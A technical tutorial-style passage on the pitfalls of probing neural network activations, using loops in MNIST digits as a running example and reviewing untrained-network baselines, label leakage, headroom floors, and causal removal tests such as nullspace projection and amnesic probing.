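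| ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before any context | 93.7%, 173 | 96.3%, 302 |
| First layer with context | 97.5%, 96 | 91.9%, 515 |

On the plain word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Description length identified the real task in all ten probe settings tested on these vectors, while accuracy was misleading in eight. The variational code also removed units the probe did not need. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

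Description length is unlikely to separate loops from random groupings of digits so clearly. In the language task, a probe has to store a random tag for every word in a large vocabulary, but a random yes or no for each of ten digits takes only ten bits. The difference would appear mainly at the start of training. If loops had their own direction, a few examples with and without loops might be enough to find it, whereas learning a random grouping requires seeing all ten digits, which takes about 29 random images on average. The first blocks should therefore be very small, and the result should be averaged over many random orders of the images.

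### Why untrained networks give good scores

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, given the same images. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and got 96.3% on parts of speech with a linear probe, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which every layer above the word vectors was random. Accuracy was 97.8% for the first trained layer and 95.7% for the random one. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one.

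Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that such scores are to be expected when the representation is rich enough. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a random feature of the image $x$, for example the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of its pixels, where $\omega$ stands for the random weights. Suppose the target $z(x)$ is a weighted average over all the features that the random draw could produce:

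$$z(x)=\mathbb E_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)].$$

A linear probe on $d$ random features can then estimate $z$ much as an opinion poll estimates an average. It gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to $\beta(\omega_i)$ and averages over the sample. The expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $K$ limits the size of the features and $R^2$ limits the average of $\beta(\omega)^2$. For $k$ targets,

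$$d\;\ge\;\frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

features are enough to keep the total squared error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With one target, $K=1$, $R=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 800 features (an illustrative case).

The proof requires a target that changes smoothly with the image, and $R$ grows as the target becomes more irregular. Ink intensity is a natural candidate for such a target. A loop label jumps from 0 to 1 when a single pixel crosses the threshold, so it either violates the condition or satisfies it only with a very large $R$. An untrained network should therefore be harder to beat on intensity than on loops. How well 64 random features will do has to be measured, because the theorem only describes the limit of large $d$.

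### Three tests beyond forward decoding

Kutluozen and colleagues use three diagnostics to distinguish two situations in which a linear probe succeeds. In the first, which they call a linear world model, the probed features account for most of the variation in the activations. In the second, the features are readable but occupy a small part of a large, curved representation.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activations $f$ from the features $z$:

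$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert f-W_{\text{rev}}z-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert f-\mathbb E f\rVert^2}.$$

If one of 64 activations equals the feature and the other 63 are unrelated to it with the same variance, a forward probe is perfect, but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is only 1/64, or about 0.016. Few representations could reach 1, because $r$ independent features can explain at most $r$ directions. The ceiling is

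$$C_r=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the activations along their principal components, from largest to smallest. The ratio $R^2_{\text{rev}}/C_r$ is the share of the attainable variance that the features take up.

Spectral concentration tests whether the features lie in the leading directions. It keeps the top $r$ principal components, rescales each to unit variance, and computes the reverse $R^2$ on these alone. The third diagnostic, out-of-distribution generalization, trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

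To check the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true features. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small nonlinear network. Some copies remained untrained. Others learned to report the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the results for networks with 1,024 features:

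| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Variance in the top two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 80% |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | about 25% |

The untrained network reached a forward $R^2$ close to 1 with only about 100 features, so forward decoding did not distinguish it from a trained one. Weight decay penalizes the large weights needed to read the numbers from directions with little variance, which probably explains why it moved the numbers into the leading directions. In the third test, the probes learned from points near the center of the square and predicted points near its edge. The untrained network did clearly worse than the trained one when it was small but nearly matched it at large widths. Spectral concentration also became less decisive as the networks grew, since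 the untrained network's value rose from 0.16 with 4 features to 0.71 with 1,024.

None of this distinguishes loops from arbitrary groupings of digits. Suppose the activations form ten equally common, tight clusters, all at the same distance from one another. A label that is "yes" for four digits and "no" for six then explains one ninth of the variance. That is also the ceiling for one feature, so the label reaches 100% of the ceiling. Any other grouping does the same. Reverse predictivity for loops is therefore informative only when compared with its values for random groupings.

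### Results on pretrained vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, each available in an underwater style and a Western style. The probes predict the figures' positions (12 numbers) from a single vector for the whole image. In each cell, the first value is for the pretrained network and the second is for an untrained copy.

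| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
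| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Untrained networks had forward scores, which measure how well a probe decodes positions from a network's outputs, of between 0.45 and 0.74, at least half of what the pretrained networks achieved. Reverse predictivity, which measures how well positions predict the outputs, was at least seven times higher in the pretrained networks than in the untrained ones. Even in the pretrained networks, positions explained only about a quarter to two fifths of the variance they could have explained. Positions could be decoded better from the larger DINOv3 models than from the smallest one, but they accounted for a smaller share of the larger models'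 variance. Transfer between styles distinguished most pretrained networks from their untrained copies, but it did not distinguish CLIP from its untrained copy.

Results differed on simpler images, which are closer to MNIST. On dSprites, which shows a single plain shape on an empty background, DINOv3-B/16 decoded the features better than its untrained copies (0.42 against 0.16), but its reverse $R^2$ was far lower (0.09 against 0.61). In such images, position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and an untrained network whose output stays close to its input keeps that variation. Brightness could have the same effect on digits, so a high reverse score for intensity might mean only that the network has changed the image very little.

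Results on an earlier set of drawings by the same group, each showing one smiley face, suggest which features an untrained network preserves. Untrained DINOv3-B/16 matched the pretrained version on the face's position, size and skin color, with $R^2$ above 0.85. On eye color and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, it reached at most 0.23, while the pretrained network reached 0.67–0.99. An untrained network should therefore preserve intensity, which resembles skin color, better than a small loop at the top of an 8, which is more like an eye.

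The comparison also has to be fair to both networks. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones, so the same penalty on large weights restrained their probe much more. Untrained DINOv3-B/16 scored a forward $R^2$ of only 0.33 with a fixed penalty, but 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation. The fixed penalty would therefore have accounted for more than half of the apparent benefit of training.

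For the small MNIST transformer, the baseline would be several untrained copies with different random weights, probed at the same attachment point and with the penalty tuned separately for each. Running the random groupings on these copies too makes it possible to see what training changed. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Network | Loops | Random groupings, average |
|---|---|---|
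| Trained | 97% | 98% |
| Untrained | 88% | 80% |
| Gain from training | 9 points | 18 points |

Here, training the network raised the probe's score on arbitrary groupings of digits twice as much as its score on loops, as one would expect from a network that learned to tell digits apart. Before training, the probe scored eight points higher on loops, which suggests that loops are easier to read from the image than a typical grouping of digits.

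## When does a probe read something else that goes with the feature?

A probe can predict loops accurately just by identifying the digit, because most 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s have loops and most other digits do not. This problem is called label leakage, and it occurs when a probe predicts a named feature through the class label or another quantity correlated with the feature. Testing on new images does not reveal the problem, because the same correlation holds in those images.

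### How well the digit alone predicts loops

The digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 make up 23,641 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 39.4%. Suppose that 95% of them have a closed loop and that 10% of the other digits do (illustrative rates). A probe that answers "loop" for those four digits and "no loop" for the rest then has an accuracy of

$$0.394\times0.95+0.606\times0.90\approx0.92 .$$

The probe has no information about the loop in any particular image, yet its AUC is about 0.91 and its accuracy is 92%. That accuracy looks strong because always answering "no loop" would be right only 57% of the time.

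Published descriptions of loops in MNIST tend to be qualitative. According to *Tropical Coordinates on the Space of Persistence Barcodes* (2016), 1, 5 and 7 never have loops, 0, 6 and 9 always have one, 8 has two, and loops in 2, 3 and 4 depend on the writer's style. If 1, 5 and 7 have none, the illustrative 10% means about 20% of 2s, 3s and 4s have loops. "Always" is probably too strong, though, because a hurried writer can leave the top of a 9 open. A hole-counting program can measure how often each digit has a loop, and a probing study should report these rates because they determine how well the digit alone predicts loops.

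Some studies define the feature by the image's class. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that finds rules about neurons, such as "if this neuron is above one value and that neuron is below another, the feature is present". It labels every 0, 6, 8 and 9 as having the feature "Circle", and every other digit as lacking it. The best rule for "Circle" was correct for 99% of the test images it selected, but it selected only 30% of the images with that label. An open 6 counts as having a circle and a closed 4 does not, so the result is about a group of four digits, not loops. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) uses the same four digits as its "closed loops" category when it tests AI agents that see only part of a digit at a time. Nearly all the agents did worst on this category, but any other property these digits share could be the reason.

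### Testing within one digit

If every test image is a 4, knowing the digit does not help to tell which images have loops. A probe that has learned only the digit gives all of them the same score, as the illustrative rates show:

| Test images | Accuracy of a digit-only probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | 92% | 0.91 |
| 4s, 20% of them closed | 80% | 0.50 |
| 9s, 95% of them closed | 95% | 0.50 |

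Within a digit, accuracy stays high because most images have the same label, but AUC falls to chance because the probe cannot rank closed 4s above open ones.

The earlier recipe leaves about 12,000 test images, about 1,170 of them 4s. If 20% of the 4s are closed, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.02, so a score above 0.54 would be unlikely by chance. Only about 60 of the 9s would be open, so the standard error for 9s would be nearly twice as large. Both standard errors are calculated as if the images were independent, but 4s by the same writer are not.

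A probe trained on all digits may fail this test even if the activations contain information about loops. The digit predicts most of the labels, so the fit may give little weight to a weaker loop signal. Another probe trained only on 4s can't use the digit to predict the labels. About 3,500 of the recipe's 36,000 training images for the probe are 4s, which is plenty to fit 64 weights.

Testing a probe within one digit class holds the label fixed, but the network's uncertainty about the class can still vary. A closed 4 looks more like a 9 than an open 4 does, so the network probably gives it a higher score for 9. A probe could use that difference to rank the 4s without a separate representation of loops. One check is to predict loops among the 4s from the network's ten output scores and see whether the attention output does better. Another is to train the probe on 4s and test it on 2s or 6s,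 where resemblance to a 9 should be less useful. Testing on 9s would be less convincing, because the difference between the scores for 4 and 9 could separate open from closed shapes in both digits.

Images whose loops contradict their class provide a similar test. In *PFlow-T*, Khilar (2026) trained an image generator on the digits 0, 1 and 8 and controlled the number of loops through filled regions in its input. To check that the generator was not just producing the usual number of loops for each digit, Khilar also requested loop counts that did not match the digit. When these requests included loops, the generator produced the right number 92.0% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a standard model. When they specified no loops, both models succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, so that part of the test barely distinguished them. Results for a loop probe should likewise list open and closed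 4s separately, because a probe that never predicts a loop classifies every open 4 correctly.

### Probes trained without the concept

Photographs contain many more correlations than MNIST does. Horses usually stand on grass, for example, so a probe for horses may respond to grass. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without ever seeing its concept. They used activations from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings. The procedure for horses would be:

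1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses until it has wrongly answered "horse" 50 times.
3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 mistakes from ordinary photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new photographs with a horse and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for sink and toilet, two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

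Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the procedure partly creates it. The first probe's mistakes have activations that lie far along its own direction, so a second probe trained on them will tend to find a similar direction. Some mistakes may also share real features with the concept. For example, a horse probe that mistakes a mule for a horse may be responding to its legs and mane rather than the background.

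In their visualizations, the probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. The probe for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly using sky to tell whether the photograph was taken outdoors. The experiment also favored shortcuts, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were training images (100). All 148 ordinary probes fitted their training images perfectly, and the fit did not favor probes that read the object over probes that read its surroundings.

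### Measures other than accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of whether a probe has learned the intended concept. One, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced by random images that do not contain the concept. Another, the segmentation score, is the share of positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline, which can be calculated because a linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the image.

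Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe responds to a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its color, adding noise or replacing the background. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activations for image $i$, then

$$R=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}.$$

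The study compared ordinary probes with several alternatives. A segmentation probe learns to predict where the object is, position by position, from outlines that people have drawn. A difference-of-means probe points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. A mixed probe averages the ordinary and segmentation directions. The pooled versions use the same weights at every position, so they cannot give special importance to, say, the upper left corner. These are averages from five runs with 50 training images of each kind:

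| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

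Replacing the background reduced the ordinary probe's accuracy almost to chance. Segmentation probes did best on the new measures but were much less accurate on normal images. The pooled mixed probe matched the best normal accuracy, and its hard accuracy was only about two points below that of the best segmentation probe. Pooling improved all three measures for ordinary probes without extra labeling.

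The best hard accuracy was only 60.7%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the edited images look strange, rather than because they lack cues. Funke and colleagues, who tested their contour network on 15 altered sets of images, similarly argue that failure on unfamiliar images does not prove that a network lacks the concept. The robustness scores also need a baseline, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. For the 64 numbers of the small transformer's attention output, a random direction would score about 0.90.

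MNIST has no background scenery to replace, but a researcher can change the rest of the digit instead. They could erase the tail of a 9 while leaving its loop closed, or close the top of an open 4, and check whether the probe's answer depends on the loop. They can also compute an equivalent of the segmentation score if the probe uses the mean over patches. The probe's score is then a sum over the 16 patch tokens, so they can measure how much of the positive evidence comes from patches that the loop passes through. This is only a rough guide, because attention may have copied information about the loop into other tokens.

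### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Another approach is to calculate how well simple information predicts the feature and judge the probe by what it adds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, does this with two reference points. Let $T$ be the quantity to predict, $O$ a declared set of simple information and $I$ the full input. The floor and the ceiling are the best $R^2$ possible from each:

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

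The headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe on the activations recovers is

$$\frac{R^2\text{ of the probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The target was partly predictable from sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13. It therefore recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

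Garg also calculated floors for four influential studies of language models, using only the text or moves that the models received. For Othello, the floor was based on which player placed each disc and ignored later flips. The table gives $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest.

| What the published probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | none clearly |
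| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board as mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Age, gender, education or status of a user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | none clearly |

Predicting location from short letter sequences in place names gave an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still recovered 63–77% of the headroom, so spelling does not explain their success on these places. It may explain their success in New York City, because borough names and numbers in the text reveal much of the location.

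The results on truth depend on the test. When the floor classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of number comparison, it scored 0.97–0.99 from the wording alone, so a probe could do almost no better. When the classifier was trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the wording didn't help it, but the published probes still worked. The results on user attributes are inconclusive because the conversations came from role-play designed to reveal those attributes. A text classifier could therefore do as well as the probes whether or not the model represents its user.

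The activations might contain the extra information and still score below the floor because they have lost part of $O$. Fitting a probe to $O$ and the activations together, then measuring the gain over $O$ alone, can detect the extra information in this case.

Headroom disappears if the target depends only on $O$, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or if the input no longer reveals what else the target depends on, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. On data with more measurement noise, a probe's $R^2$ for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop doesn't show that the representation got worse, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered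 went from 78% to 82%.

### Headroom for intensity and loops

Mean intensity is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a linear readout of the pixels already reaches the maximum score of 1, and no probe can score higher.

Median ink intensity leaves some room to improve on a linear readout, but little room to improve on a prediction from mean intensity and the number of ink pixels. Multiplying mean intensity by 784 and dividing by the number of ink pixels gives roughly the average brightness of the ink, which is usually close to the median. If $O$ contains both and the floor's predictor can divide one by the other, the floor will be near 1.

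The digit class also predicts mean intensity, because some digits use more ink than others. In *BHDD* (2026), a set of handwritten Burmese digits in the same format as MNIST, the class average ranges from 12.5 for a thin hook to 26.5 for a full circle. Randomizing ink brightness does not remove this difference, so an intensity probe also needs a class floor.

For loops, with the digit class as $O$ and the illustrative rates, the floor is 92% accuracy. The ceiling is 100%, because the pixels determine the label. A probe with 97% accuracy recovers (97 − 92)/(100 − 92), or about 63%, of the headroom, while one with 93% accuracy recovers only about 13%. All of the headroom comes from images whose loop label is unusual for their digit. In the training set, these would be about 1,180 open 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s and 3,640 other digits with loops.

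If $O$ included all the pixels and the predictor had no restrictions, the floor would equal the ceiling for every visible feature, including loops. The result depends on what counts as simple information, so Garg recommends choosing $O$ before looking at the probe scores. If no single choice is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several floors, each using the same information as the previous one plus something more. For loops, the first floor could use the digit class, the second could add stroke thickness, slant and size, and the third could add the network's ten output scores. Thickness matters because a thick stroke can fill a small loop.

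### Leaks between training and test sets

A probe that separates two groups of examples can use any difference between them, including one the researcher created by accident. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes that try to detect whether a language model saw a text during training. One earlier probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on texts divided by date, where the seen and unseen texts also differed in topic and style. The probe reached only 0.54 and 0.52 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, where the two groups did not differ in date.

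Handwriting causes a similar leak if the same people wrote training and test images, so the recipe splits the images by writer. Within-digit testing alone would not expose this leak. If 20% of writers always close their 4s and the rest never do, a probe that recognizes the writer could rank the 4s perfectly without detecting loops. A linear probe with 64 inputs cannot memorize more than 500 writers individually, but it could learn that people with a certain slant or stroke thickness tend to close their 4s. Splitting by writer does not remove such a link if it also holds for new writers.

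Exact duplicates are not a concern in MNIST. Yadav and Bottou found only three in the collection MNIST's digits come from, and the one in the part MNIST used had already been removed. Near-duplicates can still appear when a researcher combines MNIST with QMNIST, which reconstructs the same digits. After small shifts are corrected, most matched training images differ by at most one gray level at any pixel, so a search for identical files would miss these pairs. Shifted, thickened or rescaled copies of an image cause the same problem if they end up in different sets, so the researcher should split the originals before making copies.

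When a researcher uses test data to choose the layer, information from that data leaks into the result. Researchers usually account for repeated use of test data with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of experiments. With 500 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% interval is about ±2.6 points for one planned experiment and ±4.5 points for 60. Reusing test data affects comparisons between probes less. In the earlier example with 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 digits, Yadav and Bottou calculate that the difference would remain significant in a series of up to 4,545 comparisons. Reused test data can therefore still show which of two layers is better, even when it exaggerates the better layer's score.

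### What the remedies cost

Testing within each digit needs no new labels, but it reduces the sample and leaves out digits whose feature label never varies. Labeling errors do the most harm when one label is rare, so someone should manually check the 9s labeled "open".

Balancing the training data removes the link between digit and loop by including equal numbers of open and closed images of each digit. At the illustrative rates, this would leave fewer than 6,000 of the 36,000 images. Weighting the images would keep all of them, but an open 9 would count 19 times as much as a closed one, so a few wrong labels could change the result.

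Both methods require labels for the correlated property as well as the feature. Most methods for making a network itself stop relying on a shortcut also need such labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several, and all but one require labels showing which images contain the misleading property. MNIST already includes digit labels, but with photographs, someone has to suspect that the probe relies on grass and then label the grass. Segmentation probes need an outline of every object, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that such probes tend to favor textures and do not suit concepts without a location.

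Edited images can separate loops from digits directly, but they may test the network on shapes that nobody writes. Splitting the data by writer makes the estimates somewhat less precise, because there are far fewer independent writers than images.

The earlier control, which shuffles loop labels within each digit, can also serve as a permutation test that accounts for the choice of layer. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats the full search for the best layer and attachment point and records the highest score. The score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of these. Refitting the probe after each shuffle matters. In one of Braun's simulations with no real effect, a method that kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted it. With 60 settings, 200 shuffles and five networks, the test needs 60,000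 fits, which is practical for linear probes on 64 numbers.

Any correction also adds uncertainty. Braun subtracted an estimate of how well superficial differences between texts could explain a probe's success, and found one significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. When Braun included the uncertainty of that estimate, the p-value rose to 0.0745. Uncertainty about the floor for loops can matter just as much. If the floor could be anywhere between 91% and 93%, a probe with 93% accuracy might recover anywhere from none to 22% of the headroom.

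## Does the network use the feature that the probe finds?

A network can carry information that has no effect on its answer. In the last layer of the small MNIST transformer, for example, only the class token's attention output can affect the ten digit scores. A probe might detect loops perfectly from the attention outputs at the 16 patch tokens, but replacing all of those outputs with zeros would not change the scores.

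The final classification step multiplies the class token's 64 numbers by a matrix with ten rows, one per digit, so the vector can change in at least 54 independent directions without changing any score. Information can remain in these directions because training doesn't penalize it and the residual stream carries earlier contents forward unless a later layer cancels them. A probe can therefore find a feature that the network doesn't use. Testing for use requires changing the activations and running the rest of the network on the result.

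### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest change deletes whatever the probe reads. For a probe with weights $w$, the projection

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

gives $w\cdot h'=0$ for every image, so the probe's output no longer depends on the image. All directions at right angles to $w$ stay as they were.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for images with a loop and (−2, −1) for the rest. The first number is noisier, so the probe gives more weight to the second and learns $w=(3,4)$. For the loop average, $w\cdot h=10$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2=25$, so the projection subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

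| Illustrative averages | Loop | No loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| After removing (3, 4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| After also removing (4, −3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the projection, the first probe can no longer separate the two groups, but a new probe with weights (4, −3) can. It scores them 5 and −5, the same as it would have before the projection. If the next layer of the network used only that direction, removing (3, 4) would not change its output, even though the output depended on loops.

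*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the step, using a method called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a probe, projects out the probe's direction, trains another probe on what is left, and continues until no new probe is more accurate than always giving the most common answer. For a yes-or-no feature, each round removes one dimension. In word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might recover the information in the same way and use it.

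Each round can also delete other information. In the two-dimensional example, the second round erases everything. Removing the direction that joins the two averages, here (2, 1), deletes less. It brings both averages to (0, 0) in one step and leaves the variation along (1, −2) intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

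### Amnesic probing

To test whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020, *Amnesic Probing*) deleted them from its final vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, the model could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

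| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use, since removing it caused a 32-point drop, compared with about 4 points for the random control. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing it caused no drop. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of the drop, though six is a small sample for a correlation. The largest drop came from removing grammatical relations, but it is the least informative because the removal deleted 96% of the dimensions, and deleting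 that many at random was nearly as destructive.

The result for phrases also depends on the task, since a model can make some use of a feature in one task and none in another. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from the model, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly below the 57.5% for the random control.

### What a drop in accuracy supports

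If deleting the probe's directions hurts the classifier more than the control does, the classifier uses something in those directions, though not necessarily the named feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe put weight on other features even under conditions that strongly favored using only the intended concept. For loops, the obvious other feature is which digit the image shows, so deleting the probe's direction may remove whatever information separates an 8 from a 3, including the shape of the strokes.

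Random directions are a weak control for this problem. In a 64-dimensional space, a random direction captures on average 1/64 of the variance, while a probe for any property of the digits tends to pick a direction in which the digits differ. A stricter control removes the directions of probes trained on random groupings of the digits. If removing those directions lowers performance as much as removing the loop direction does, the drop is not evidence that the network uses loops.

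In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted property by attaching the correct label to each modified vector and retraining the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. The equivalent for the digit classifier is to attach the loop label and retrain the final step. The result needs careful interpretation, because a loop label also helps to identify the digit and could compensate for unrelated damage.

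Projection can also do harm by producing unusual activations. If the loop component is normally between 4 and 9, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received. Replacing the component with its average over all images also removes its variation between images, but keeps it within the normal range.

The test should measure the classifier's answer, not the probe's. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a vision transformer for the distance of each image patch from the camera. Deleting the probe's direction raised the probe's error by 49–165%, while deleting a random direction hardly changed it at most layers. But a linear probe without its direction outputs the constant $b$ for every patch, so its error would rise whether or not the network used distance. The size of the rise depends on how far $b$ is from the typical distance.

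### What no drop supports

An unchanged answer may mean that the network doesn't use the feature, but Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or another route through the network can also preserve the behavior. The (4, −3) direction in the example is such a copy. Other copies may be in another head, another token or the residual stream, which bypasses the attention layer.

Later layers can also restore a feature that was removed earlier. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. In the MNIST transformer, the class token could lose its loop component in layer two and get it back from the patch tokens in layer three. If removing a feature from one attention output has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.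 A stronger test removes the feature from the class token after every layer.

A more basic failure is incomplete removal. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) checks for this with separate validation probes trained only on unmodified activations, because the frozen network has not adapted to modified ones either. After a perfect removal, these probes should give every value of the feature the same probability, which is 50% for whether a loop is present. The check needs several kinds of probe, because another linear probe that had also learned (3, 4) would miss the copy along (4, −3).

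The feature can also be removed partially. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses $h'=h-\alpha UU^{\top}h$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal. If the digit scores shift gradually as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the effect is less likely to come from a few images crossing a decision boundary.

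### Copying the loop component of an 8 into a 3

Patching replaces part of the activations for one image with the corresponding part from another. With $\hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert$, copying the loop component of an 8 into a 3 gives

$$h_3'=h_3+(\hat w\cdot h_8-\hat w\cdot h_3)\,\hat w .$$

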